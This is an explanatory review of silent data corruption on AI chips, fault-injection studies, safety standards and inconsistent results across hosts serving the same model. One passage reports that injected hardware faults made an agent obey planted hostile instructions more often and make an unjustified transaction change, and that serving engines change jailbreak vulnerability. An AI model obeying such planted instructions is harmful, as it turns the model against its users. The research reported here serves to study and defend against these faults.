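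Whole-number arithmetic avoids most of these difficulties. In *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, Mistry, Saha and Biswas describe a quantised network's calculations bit by bit as a mixed-integer program, for processors that have only whole-number arithmetic. The proof therefore applies to the numbers the device computes. It should also hold on devices that add in a different order, provided the sums fit into the space reserved for them. But it certifies the quantised network, not the 32-bit original, so a developer who quantises a network after certifying it needs a new certificate.

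Jia and Rinard suggest a related method for networks that still run in floating point. If all inputs and weights are multiples of fixed step sizes, every exact sum is a multiple of the product of the two steps. If the rounding error is less than half that product, the software can recover the exact result by rounding each computed sum to the nearest multiple. Different kernels then give identical answers, although the coarser numbers may make the network less accurate. Like the other proofs, a proof that relies on this method assumes that the chip carries out each operation correctly.

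## Hardware that computes wrongly

A chip can pass its factory tests, work for months and then start multiplying certain pairs of numbers incorrectly. If the program keeps running with the wrong value and gives no warning, the error is called silent data corruption.

Hardware can compute wrongly because of a transient fault or a permanent defect. A transient fault happens once on a healthy chip, for example when cosmic radiation flips a bit, and the error disappears when the chip repeats the calculation. A permanent defect is a flaw or damage in the chip, so the same device keeps making errors, though perhaps rarely. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, trained a small language model 50 times with identical settings on one defective GPU, and only one run went visibly wrong. Karamat (2025), in *BitFlipScope*, lists deliberate attacks as another cause of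 flipped bits.

Correct chips also give different results when they add numbers in different orders, but these differences vanish once the software fixes the order. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) used this to study 15 faulty nodes (servers with several AI chips) that had failed a cloud provider's tests. With the order fixed, 15 healthy nodes gave identical results, to the last bit, so any deviation on a faulty node had to come from its hardware. When the order isn't fixed, harmless variation can hide a defect. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that moving a training job from 64 to 128 GPUs changed the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, by more than a defective GPU did.

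### One changed bit

The 16-bit format float16 has one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the digits. It stores 0.75 as

0 01110 1000000000

The exponent bits 01110 stand for 14, from which the format subtracts 15. The first digit bit adds a half to an unwritten 1, so the value is 1.5 × 2⁻¹. The effect of a flipped bit depends on its position:

| Flipped bit | Stored bits | Value |
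|---|---|---|
| None | 0 01110 1000000000 | 0.75 |
| Lowest digit bit | 0 01110 1000000001 | 0.7505 |
| Highest digit bit | 0 01110 0000000000 | 0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0 01111 1000000000 | 1.5 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 0 00110 1000000000 | 0.0029 |
| Highest exponent bit | 0 11110 1000000000 | 49,152 |
| Sign bit | 1 01110 1000000000 | −0.75 |

In a floating-point format with five exponent bits, the highest exponent bit is 0 for ordinary numbers below 1, and flipping it multiplies them by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. In BF16, which has eight exponent bits, the same flip turns 0.75 into about 2.6 × 10³⁸.

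Suppose a weight is 0.75, its input is 0.2, and the other products in the sum add up to 3.1. The correct total is 3.25. If the weight's lowest digit bit flips, the exact total becomes 3.2501. Neighbouring float16 numbers are about 0.002 apart at this size, so the result rounds back to 3.25. If the weight's highest exponent bit flips, the total is about 9,834, and the next layer receives a number about 3,000 times too large.

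Clipping can limit even this damage. With an input of −0.2, the correct total would be 2.95 and the corrupted one about −9,827. A function that replaces negative numbers with zero then passes on 0 instead of 2.95, which reduces the error from about 9,830 to 2.95. Later layers combine the wrong value with many correct ones, and the top-1 label or next token changes only if enough of the error remains to change which score is highest.

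In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) measured how the position of a flipped bit affects Phi-3.5-mini, a small language model that correctly answers 84 per cent of the yes-or-no questions in the BoolQ benchmark. They flipped one bit of an intermediate result while the model was reading the question. Accuracy fell to 62.79 per cent when they flipped the highest exponent bit, but stayed at 80.46 per cent or above for every other position. When they chose the bit at random, the average loss was 1.29 points. The highest exponent bit alone could explain nearly all of that loss, since losing 21.21 points in one case out of 16 averages 1.33.

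### How common defective chips are

Google and Facebook both described the problem in ordinary processors in 2021. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reported a few faulty cores per several thousand machines at Google, where a core is one of a processor's separate computing units. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) reported tests on hundreds of thousands of machines at Facebook. Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) describes a case from that work in which a processor error left rows missing from a database.

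The figures are higher for AI accelerators. Meta (2025) puts silent corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for radiation-induced bit flips. At the higher rate, a cluster of 16,000 accelerators would contain about 16 faulty ones.

The most detailed count comes from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. During 35 million GPU-hours of training, Lei and colleagues' detection software, AEGIS, found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs. This is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days for a job on 10,000 GPUs. All the incidents came from permanent defects. The number of incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the period to 5 in the second, as engineers removed the faulty GPUs.

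Ma and colleagues cite reports from other laboratories that give similar intervals. Google estimated that silent corruption occurred every week or two during Gemini training, and Meta attributed six interruptions to it in 54 days of training Llama 3. But Meta's figure covers only corruption that stopped the job. Of ByteDance's 18 incidents, 15 caused no visible failure, so Meta may well have had more than six incidents.

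Testing chips only when they are new misses defects that appear later. Zheng and colleagues examined 23 defective GPUs, also at ByteDance. Only 25 per cent of the defects appeared in tests before deployment, while another 25 per cent appeared within two months, 10 per cent within six months and 40 per cent after about a year. The manufacturer's analysis suggests that heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that Meta has also found silent corruption on AMD's GPUs, but doesn't give a rate.

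### What corruption does to training

Ma and colleagues trained identical models on pairs of nodes, one faulty and one healthy, and compared the results. In individual computations, the worst faulty node got about 3 per cent of the values wrong in one type of calculation, while three others made no errors. In the gradients, which training uses to adjust the weights, the error never exceeded 5.1 per cent of the gradient's size in any training step on any node.

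Small errors still made the weights on every faulty node drift steadily away from those on the healthy one, although the loss was almost identical. One node computed correctly for the first 450 steps, and then its model began to drift. Most models drifted at a similar speed however often their nodes made errors, which suggests that an error merely starts the training on a different path.

Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned an existing language model on several sets of questions. Most of the faulty nodes produced models about as accurate as the healthy node's, and the models' answers differed no more than they would after reshuffling the training data. On one node, however, the loss jumped near the end of one task, and the resulting model scored 0 per cent on that task, compared with 90.79 per cent for the healthy node's model. The same node produced normal models for two other tasks. When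 the loss jumped earlier, on other nodes, training had time to recover.

Each of these models trained entirely on one faulty node, which makes the effects easier to see than in a large job with one bad node among thousands. The experiments were also short, and the loss never jumped when the researchers trained a model from scratch, though it does in production. Zheng and colleagues describe ten runs that started from the same saved model on the same cluster, six of which had sudden jumps in loss at different steps. A software bug would normally appear at the same point each time, but engineers usually suspect software first and can lose weeks looking for a bug that doesn't exist.

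Researchers can also inject faults, deliberately causing errors in working hardware or software. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026) injected faults during the training of language models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights. The faults caused invalid numbers, brief jumps in loss and lasting changes to the weights. Repeating the latest training step whenever a monitor detected a suspicious update prevented most of the harm.

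*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that when faults occurred while a model was processing text, they did lasting damage mainly in the calculations that determine which earlier tokens it attends to. During the calculation of gradients, the damage depended more on the size of the numbers than on where the fault occurred.

### Faults in running models

In their full study, Huang and colleagues flipped single bits in three language models with up to 8.5 billion weights and tested them on 13 benchmarks. They injected ten faults per question in each setting, either into a weight or an intermediate result. Averaged over the three models, accuracy fell by at most about 4 points on multiple-choice questions and 5 on programming. They also flipped two bits of the same weight in Phi-3.5-mini. Its average accuracy fell from about 65.5 per cent without faults to 63.97 per cent with one flipped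 bit and 61.92 per cent with two.

In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) tested agents, which are language models that use tools and react to the results. They compared more than 4,300 runs, each with two bits flipped in one randomly chosen weight, with more than 2,400 runs without faults. On a set of smart-home tasks, the faults reduced accuracy from 75.6 to 71.4 per cent.

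Outcomes varied widely around this modest average. In most runs little changed, but in some the model repeated a single token until it reached its limit, and these runs produced 96 per cent of the extra text that the faults caused. Agents never recovered from such repetition, but they did recover from some badly formed tool requests, either by noticing that the intended change had not happened or by checking the request against the tool's required format. The most worrying runs looked normal, including one in which the agent made an unjustified change to a transaction using a correctly formed request that no format check would reject.

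Averages can also hide changes in security. One benchmark tests whether agents obey hostile instructions planted in the data they read. Random faults barely changed the success rate of these attacks on Qwen3.6-27B, which was 32.5 per cent with faults and 32.7 per cent without. Rubey and colleagues then took one fault that had led to a successful attack and ran the damaged model on the whole benchmark. The success rate rose from 31 to 43 per cent overall, and from 57 to 92 per cent on tasks that involve the messaging service Slack. The model also completed slightly more of its ordinary tasks, 58 per cent instead of 56, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. Because the researchers chose a fault that they knew was harmful, the result shows that such faults exist but not how common they are.

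In a third benchmark, agents can take harmful actions. Faults raised the share of runs in which Qwen3.6-27B did so from 33.3 to 42.2 per cent, but slightly lowered it for two other models. These differences may be partly due to chance, and Rubey and colleagues call for more rigorous statistics.

Saurabh Jha's group tested self-driving systems with AVFI, Kayotee and later DriveFI, and found the same contrast between typical and worst cases. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Jha, Banerjee and colleagues injected 5,000 random faults into simulated driving, and none caused a safety violation. Of the single-bit faults, 1.93 per cent led to wrong throttle, brake or steering commands, but the car recovered every time. Another 7.35 per cent crashed or froze the system, which a backup computer could probably handle. The driving software recalculates its commands many times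 a second and smooths them, so a single wrong value rarely lasts long enough to matter.

DriveFI then searched for dangerous combinations of fault and traffic situation among 98,400 candidates. It picked 561 in less than four hours, and 460 of them proved hazardous, all in 68 of 7,200 scenes. In one example, another car had just cut in, leaving a safety margin of 2 metres, when the fault raised the throttle setting from 0.2 to 0.6. The selected faults were also more severe than the random ones, because they set a whole output of the driving software to its lowest or highest value. Comparing the two results therefore doesn't show how much of the danger came from the timing and how much from the size of the error.

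### Do injected faults resemble real ones?

Most of these experiments change one or two bits of a single value, but real faults often look different. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes a simulation of a GPU's individual logic gates that took more than three million hours of simulator time. Single-bit flips made up a minority of the bit-flip errors, and wrong values appeared at regular intervals in the output. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) cites radiation tests in which whole rectangular blocks of values were wrong.

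Lei and colleagues found a similar pattern on a production GPU. In a 768 by 2,048 matrix, the errors came mostly in groups of four neighbours, repeated at regular distances. The researchers traced them to one of the chip's execution units, which made mistakes only with the matrix multiplication instruction and handled the same numbers correctly with other instructions.

The errors caused by real defects also depend on the data. Zheng and colleagues ran the same multiplication on three defective GPUs with inputs from different ranges. In 32-bit arithmetic, two gave wrong results for every range, while the third did so only for some, and its results were off by less than 0.001 on average. Randomly flipping an exponent bit does not simulate the third GPU's errors well.

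The mismatch can bias results in either direction. Injecting one random flip into one calculation understates the harm from a defect that corrupts the same operation thousands of times a day. But random flips may overstate the harm if they hit the highest exponent bit more often than real arithmetic faults do. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) presents a tool that works somewhat closer to the hardware. It changes values in a GPU's registers, which hold the numbers currently in use, and can inject several faults in one run. Injection is a good way to find the parts of a model that need protection, but measuring how often users receive wrong answers requires records from working fleets.

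### What the protections miss

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with each group of data bits. The usual code corrects one flipped bit and detects two. It does not catch a wrong sum from a faulty arithmetic circuit, because the memory computes check bits that match the wrong sum. On the defective GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied, the memory's error counts were unrelated to the wrong results, and temperatures and clock speeds were normal. The memory itself can also fail. In one of Lei and colleagues' cases, a single bit of a stored number changed and the error correction did not react.

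Range checks reject values that are implausibly large. They would catch an error that changed 0.75 to 49,152, but not one that changed it to 0.7505 or −0.75. AEGIS includes a check for unusual values, which raised 21 warnings. Eleven came from GPUs with reproducible faults, and six from a single suspect GPU whose fault the engineers could not reproduce. Three others came early in training, when such values are common, and were probably false alarms.

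Checksums test a matrix multiplication by computing its row totals in two ways. Suppose a chip multiplies two small tables:

(1 2; 3 4) × (5 6; 7 8) = (19 22; 43 50)

One way to check a chip's matrix multiplication is to compare sums. Suppose the first row of the first matrix is 1 and 2, and the rows of the second matrix add up to 11 and 15. The first row of the result should then add up to 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41, and the correct values, 19 and 22, do. If the chip returned 23 instead of 22, the row would add up to 42 and the check would detect the error. It would miss two errors that cancel out, such as 18 and 23 in place of 19 and 22.

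Rounding is a bigger problem because it makes the two totals differ slightly even on a healthy chip. Ma and colleagues found that checksums did not detect corruption reliably on their faulty nodes. Lei and colleagues improved the checksums by adding up the totals in 32 bits before the chip rounds the results to 16. In their tests, errors had to be roughly 10,000 times larger for 16-bit checksums to detect them at a comparable rate. But many training programs use the chip maker's closed libraries, and *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) points out that outside developers can't build checks into those libraries.

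Repeating a computation and comparing the results catches errors of any size, as long as healthy hardware always gives the same answer. Doing everything twice would normally double the work. *SpareTrain* (Park, Kim and colleagues) reduced the overhead to between 3 and 14 per cent on up to 32 GPUs by using idle time and calculations that training repeats anyway. For running models, Huang and colleagues propose repeating only the first token of an answer, which makes the whole answer take 3.37 per cent longer to produce. This caught 82.2 per cent of the harmful faults they injected before or during that token. Most of the others had already damaged the model's stored record of the question, so both attempts gave the same wrong token. Repetition can also miss a permanent defect if both attempts use the same faulty circuit and it produces the same error each time.

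AEGIS combines these methods. It uses quick checks to pick out suspicious calculations, repeats those when the GPU is idle, and compares values that training already computes twice. Checking only a sample of the matrix multiplications kept the slowdown to 0.86 per cent. Other tests later revealed one more faulty GPU, whose error had occurred in a part of the model that AEGIS did not cover.

Operators can instead take GPUs out of service and test them, but standard tests rarely use the numbers and operations that trigger a particular defect. Zheng and colleagues report that such tests missed more than 60 per cent of defective GPUs. Lei and colleagues found that the manufacturer's tests, which take hours, identified only two of eight faulty machines that had passed earlier screening.

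Zheng and colleagues therefore repeat the exact training steps that went wrong, on two groups of GPUs that should give identical results, and narrow the search to one device. ByteDance has dealt with 40 incidents this way. Checking the output of every kernel would locate the error more precisely, but it makes a run almost eight times as long. Close monitoring can also change the timing on the chip enough to suppress the fault. On two defective GPUs, errors became rarer when the researchers recorded intermediate results, so a GPU that passes a closely monitored test may still fail in normal use.

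## What safety standards and evaluation reports ask about the stack

A developer may measure 90 per cent accuracy on a server, then run the model on a phone with 8-bit weights and a different kernel library. The developer can claim the same accuracy for the phone only after testing the phone version or showing that the two versions agree closely enough.

Louloudakis recommends testing models in the configurations that developers use in production, and writes that no regulation covers accuracy and performance across configurations. The claim about regulation is still largely correct, but the thesis's review of safety standards is out of date. It leaves out a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles and predates a draft standard that deals directly with changes to the stack.

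### Standards for road vehicles

ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization, is the main functional safety standard for cars. It covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems and excludes how well those systems perform when they work as designed. Louloudakis notes that the standard does not consider neural networks unless they are part of a specific safety mechanism.

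ISO 26262 does cover much of the stack beneath a neural network. The scope of Part 8 includes confidence in software tools, qualification of software components and evaluation of hardware elements. On a plain reading, a deep learning compiler is a tool, the kernel library in the car is a component and the GPU is a hardware element. Part 8 also covers development shared between companies, where a carmaker and its suppliers have to agree on who checks what. A company can also argue that a component is "proven in use", based on its record in the field. That record is weak evidence about silent errors, because nobody may have noticed them.

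The current edition of ISO 26262 dates from 2018. On 14 October 2026, ISO opened a 12-week ballot on a new draft of Part 8, and it is also revising the parts on hardware development and semiconductors. In *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), UL Solutions, a company that tests and certifies products, expected the new edition in 2027. According to the article's Chinese version, the plans for machine learning include adapting the part on software and adding guidance on training data.

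ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but aren't good enough, such as a network that misses pedestrians in fog. Louloudakis criticises the preliminary specification, which ISO replaced with a full standard in 2022, for lacking detailed guidance on neural networks.

Silent errors are hard to assign to one standard or the other. A car's network might miss a pedestrian because the GPU multiplied wrongly, which is a malfunction, or because engineers quantised the network and this lowered the pedestrian's score, in which case the system worked as designed. The car behaves the same way in both cases, so engineers may not know which standard applies until they have found the cause.

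ISO/PAS 8800, which Louloudakis omits, covers wrong outputs from the model's own limits as well as systematic errors and random hardware errors (ISO, 2024). UL Solutions' *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence* adds that the document explains how to demonstrate confidence in AI frameworks and the software tools used to develop models. This makes it the vehicle document that most clearly covers the model, the tools and the hardware together. But it is a general guide to machine learning and, according to ISO, does not focus on the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026.

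UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first released in 2020, takes neural networks into account. Louloudakis finds that the standard does not fully address adversarial robustness and explainability, but the thesis does not discuss how UL 4600 treats compilers or chips. Although the thesis is about the stack, Louloudakis judges safety standards mainly by what they offer for testing the model.

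### Reassessment after a change of stack

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks in any field. Part 1, a technical report, gives an overview of existing methods (ISO, 2021). Part 2 covers mathematical proofs, which should start from a description that "precisely captures all possible behaviours of the system" (ISO, 2023). For a deployed model, those behaviours include rounding.

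The draft of Part 3, on statistical methods, comes closest to a rule about the stack. ISO (2025) notes that adapting a network to particular hardware, by changing its numerical precision or its "technology stack", can affect robustness. Developers who do this should then use statistical methods to check that the network still meets the thresholds from earlier testing. The assessment has to cover, where applicable, the changed arithmetic of each operation and any reordering of calculations. The draft refers readers to the clause on deployment in Part 2 for details. ISO published Part 2 two years before the Edinburgh thesis.

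In ISO documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The draft recommends the assessment, but uses "shall" for the factors the assessment has to consider. Developers also have to set and justify their thresholds before deployment, so they cannot measure a loss of accuracy first and then decide that it is acceptable.

ISO closed voting on the draft on 28 April 2026, but its status page still lists the draft as under development, so the wording may change. The passage on deployment covers deliberate adaptation to new hardware. A chip that becomes defective a year later would fall under the separate monitoring provisions, and only if its errors showed up in the test data.

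### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

ISO standards are usually voluntary, though a law or contract can require them. The EU's AI Act is binding, and its Article 15 applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. According to the European Commission's summary, *Article 15*, such a system needs an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout its life, its instructions must state how accurate it is and by which measure, and it should withstand errors, faults and inconsistencies.

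These duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. A provider whose system gives wrong answers because of a compiler bug therefore cannot simply leave the bug to the compiler's maintainers. However, the listed duties do not mention compilers, number formats or chips. If a provider declares the accuracy it measured on a server and then sells a less accurate quantised version, the declaration is misleading for that version, but the article does not specify how to compare the two.

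*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, an engineering guide from aai-institute, also notes that the Act doesn't clearly define its terms. The guide suggests containers, which package a program with the libraries it needs, as one way to help meet the requirement for consistent performance. Two types of chip can still add numbers in different orders, even when a container keeps the framework and libraries the same.

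None of this applies yet, because the start dates were postponed. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, the requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to products under Annex I, such as medical devices. The article also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which could still specify how to report a configuration.

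### Which configuration did the test use?

A reader can judge whether a test result applies to a system in use only if the evaluation report names the configuration. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, checked how often research papers do so. They used a language model to screen more than 35,000 papers from five leading conferences between 2023 and 2025, and checked samples by hand. The screening picked out 9,018 papers whose authors had run open-weight language models themselves.

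About three quarters of these papers linked to code or a project page. At least 3,860, or 43 per cent of the total, had a file specifying the software environment. Such files don't always fix exact versions and usually don't record the chip. Of the 2,257 papers without a link, only 36 per cent named the inference engine, the program that serves the model, such as vLLM or SGLang. Pape and colleagues counted 200 engines in January 2026, so a reader can't safely guess which one a paper used.

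The survey doesn't include system cards, the reports in which AI laboratories describe and evaluate new models, so its percentages don't show how often system cards name the precision, serving software or hardware. Outside evaluators often can't find out these details, because when they test a model through a company's API, they see its name and the settings they chose. The company controls the rest and can change it without notice. During the 2025 incident at Anthropic, for example, healthy and faulty servers ran under the same model name at the same time.

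For hosted models, Pape and colleagues recommend reporting the host, the exact model identifier, the date, all settings and any "system fingerprint", a code that shows when the host has changed its system. They ask for the engine and its version, the precision, the hardware, the settings and how the software formats prompts when researchers run the models themselves. They would also like the score for each question as well as the total. These details would let readers notice when the tested configuration differs from the released one, though they don't guarantee that the two match.

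One study tested how much the engine matters by running five models on five engines and, as a reference, on Hugging Face's Transformers library. The weights, GPU and 16-bit format stayed the same, each request ran alone, and the temperature was 0. The largest gap was 16.6 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 78.47 per cent of GSM8K's school mathematics problems with Transformers, but 61.87 per cent with the Ollama engine.

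The main reasons were a repetition penalty and an extra prompt token, rather than rounding. By default, Ollama makes a model less likely to repeat tokens, which is harmful in mathematics because solutions have to repeat numbers. Switching off this penalty raised the score by 11.67 points. Ollama also added an extra token to the start of the prompt, even with a setting meant to leave prompts unchanged, and removing it raised the score by 7.35 points. Another engine, LMDeploy, added the same kind of token. After the researchers removed it there, every engine except Ollama scored between 78.24 and 78.47 per cent.

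Smaller differences remained after such corrections. On GPQA, a set of 198 difficult science questions, changing a single optimisation or how an engine breaks ties moved one model's score by up to 3.54 points, or seven questions. Scores rose in some cases and fell in others, and no engine was best for every model. The choice of engine also made a difference of 8.9 points in how vulnerable DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was to prompts designed to get round its safety training, although the same default settings may account for part of this.

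### The same weights from different hosts

Anyone may host an open-weight model, and customers often choose a host by price and speed. The Chinese company Moonshot AI received complaints that its Kimi K2 models worked badly on other companies' servers, particularly when calling tools (requesting an action, such as a web search, from another program). The company's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends the same 4,000 requests to each host and compares the results with those from Moonshot's own API.

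The verifier checks whether each tool call has the required format and whether the host's model calls a tool on the same requests as the model on the official API. The second check is scored with F1, which is twice the number of requests on which both call a tool, divided by the total number of calls from both. For example, the model called a tool 1,325 times on vLLM and 1,274 times on the official API. The published scores imply that both called a tool on 1,086 requests, so F1 is 2 × 1,086 / (1,325 + 1,274), or about 84 per cent.

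The table shows some of the results for the September 2025 version of Kimi K2, which Moonshot tested on 15 November 2025:

| Host or engine | Tool calls | Correct format (%) | Agreement with official API, F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI (official) | 1,274 | 100 | Reference |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | 100 | At least 80 |
| DeepInfra | 1,365 | 100 | At least 80 |
| Chutes | 1,271 | 96.70 | At least 80 |
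| vLLM | 1,325 | 76.00 | At least 80 |
| SGLang | 1,269 | 73.13 | At least 80 |
| Baseten | 1,243 | 72.49 | At least 80 |
| Together | 1,266 | 71.96 | At least 80 |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100 | 69.52 |
| Nebius | 644 | 84.47 | 50.60 |

Repeated runs of the official API also differ from one another, because the model samples its answers at random. Their scores averaged 84 per cent, with a low of 82.71, so Moonshot accepts anything above 80. By this measure, vLLM matched the official API about as closely as the API's own runs matched each other. Nebius was clearly further off, with only about half as many tool calls.

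Several commercial hosts had almost the same share of correctly formatted calls as SGLang, which suggests a shared cause in the software. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a likely one. On vLLM, the model sometimes called tools that were unavailable in the current request. Moonshot's API prevents this with a component that restricts which tokens the model can choose, but vLLM did not yet have this component.

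The same article shows that a host can get poor results even with the correct weights. In the first test on vLLM, the model made only 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 on the official API. vLLM had dropped a setting that adds a marker for the start of the model's turn, so the model often continued the user's text instead of answering. An empty message in the conversation history also added stray characters to the prompt, and the code that reads tool calls rejected slightly unusual names. After Moonshot corrected its prompt template, valid calls rose to 1,007. All three faults were in text handling, so a test of kernels would not have found them.

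Hosts running the same model can also produce different results when some use lower precision. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 hosted versions of gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It measured how closely each version's token probabilities matched those of a reference host, with 100 meaning identical. The 13 versions in BF16 averaged 99.7, while six in an 8-bit format averaged 92.1 and scored 9 points lower on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the paper's summary puts the largest gap between hosts on mathematics and programming at 12.5 points, but its table shows 9.5 for AIME, from 41.5 to 51 per cent. The paper presents the comparison as a way to detect undisclosed quantisation. However, the hosts had labelled the six versions as 8-bit or with names such as "Turbo", so the experiment shows only that the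 method can recognise known quantisation.

The companies that made these comparisons have a commercial interest in them. Moonshot competes with the hosts it grades and uses its own API as the standard. Li, He and colleagues, who wrote *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), work for AI Ping, a service that directs requests to different hosts. They found up to 23 hosts for a single DeepSeek model and large differences in speed, maximum text length and error handling, but did not compare answer quality. Choosing among hosts raised the average speed of one model by about 90 per cent. The drawback for evaluators is that two requests to the same model name may then run in different configurations.

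### The cost of testing every configuration

Louloudakis used four frameworks, three optimisation levels and four devices, which gives a single network 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 configurations, not counting conversions. A second number format would double that to 96, and every update to a compiler or library could require new tests.

Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a newer verifier with six checks, including image tests, programming tasks and long mathematical answers that can reveal quantisation damage. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, so testing 48 configurations one after another would take about 30 days.

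The thesis recommends testing the configurations in actual use, so few developers need to test all 48. A company that runs its model on one type of server may have only one or two. Testing many configurations is much harder to avoid for an app that has to work on hundreds of phone models, or for an open-weight model whose developer doesn't control where others run it. Moonshot shares this work with hosts by giving them early access to new models, so that they can test their own systems before customers arrive.

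### Retesting, agreement checks and monitoring

A developer can save most of this work by testing one reference version thoroughly and checking whether the others agree with it. If two versions of an image classifier give the same label on 3,000 randomly chosen inputs, the developer can be about 95 per cent confident that they disagree on less than 0.1 per cent of all such inputs. Even on the slow Android phone in the 2019 study by Guo and colleagues, 3,000 images would take about 12 minutes.

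Tests of language models need some tolerance, because even a single configuration may give different answers to the same prompt. Moonshot's method of first comparing the official API with itself is a sensible way to set that tolerance, and EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* offers the same comparison in a separate testing toolkit. But if normal agreement is 84 per cent and the limit is 80, a fault that affects one request in a hundred would probably go undetected.

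Full retesting is worthwhile when a change is meant to alter the outputs. Quantisation, for example, will change some answers, and the developer needs to know whether the new answers are worse. Full retesting is also the right response when an agreement check fails. Speed needs a separate test on each device, as the slowdown in DeltaNN's experiments showed.

Neither method can find a fault that begins after release, such as a wrong server setting or a GPU that wears out. The ISO draft therefore requires developers to regularly collect representative data from use and test it against the original thresholds, more often where the risk is higher. Token Arena monitors hosts from the outside, sending each one short requests every five minutes and running a small set of quality tests every day. For a chatbot, this may limit a fault to a few hours of bad answers. But a faulty car could hit a pedestrian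 in that time, so its maker has to do more of the testing before release.
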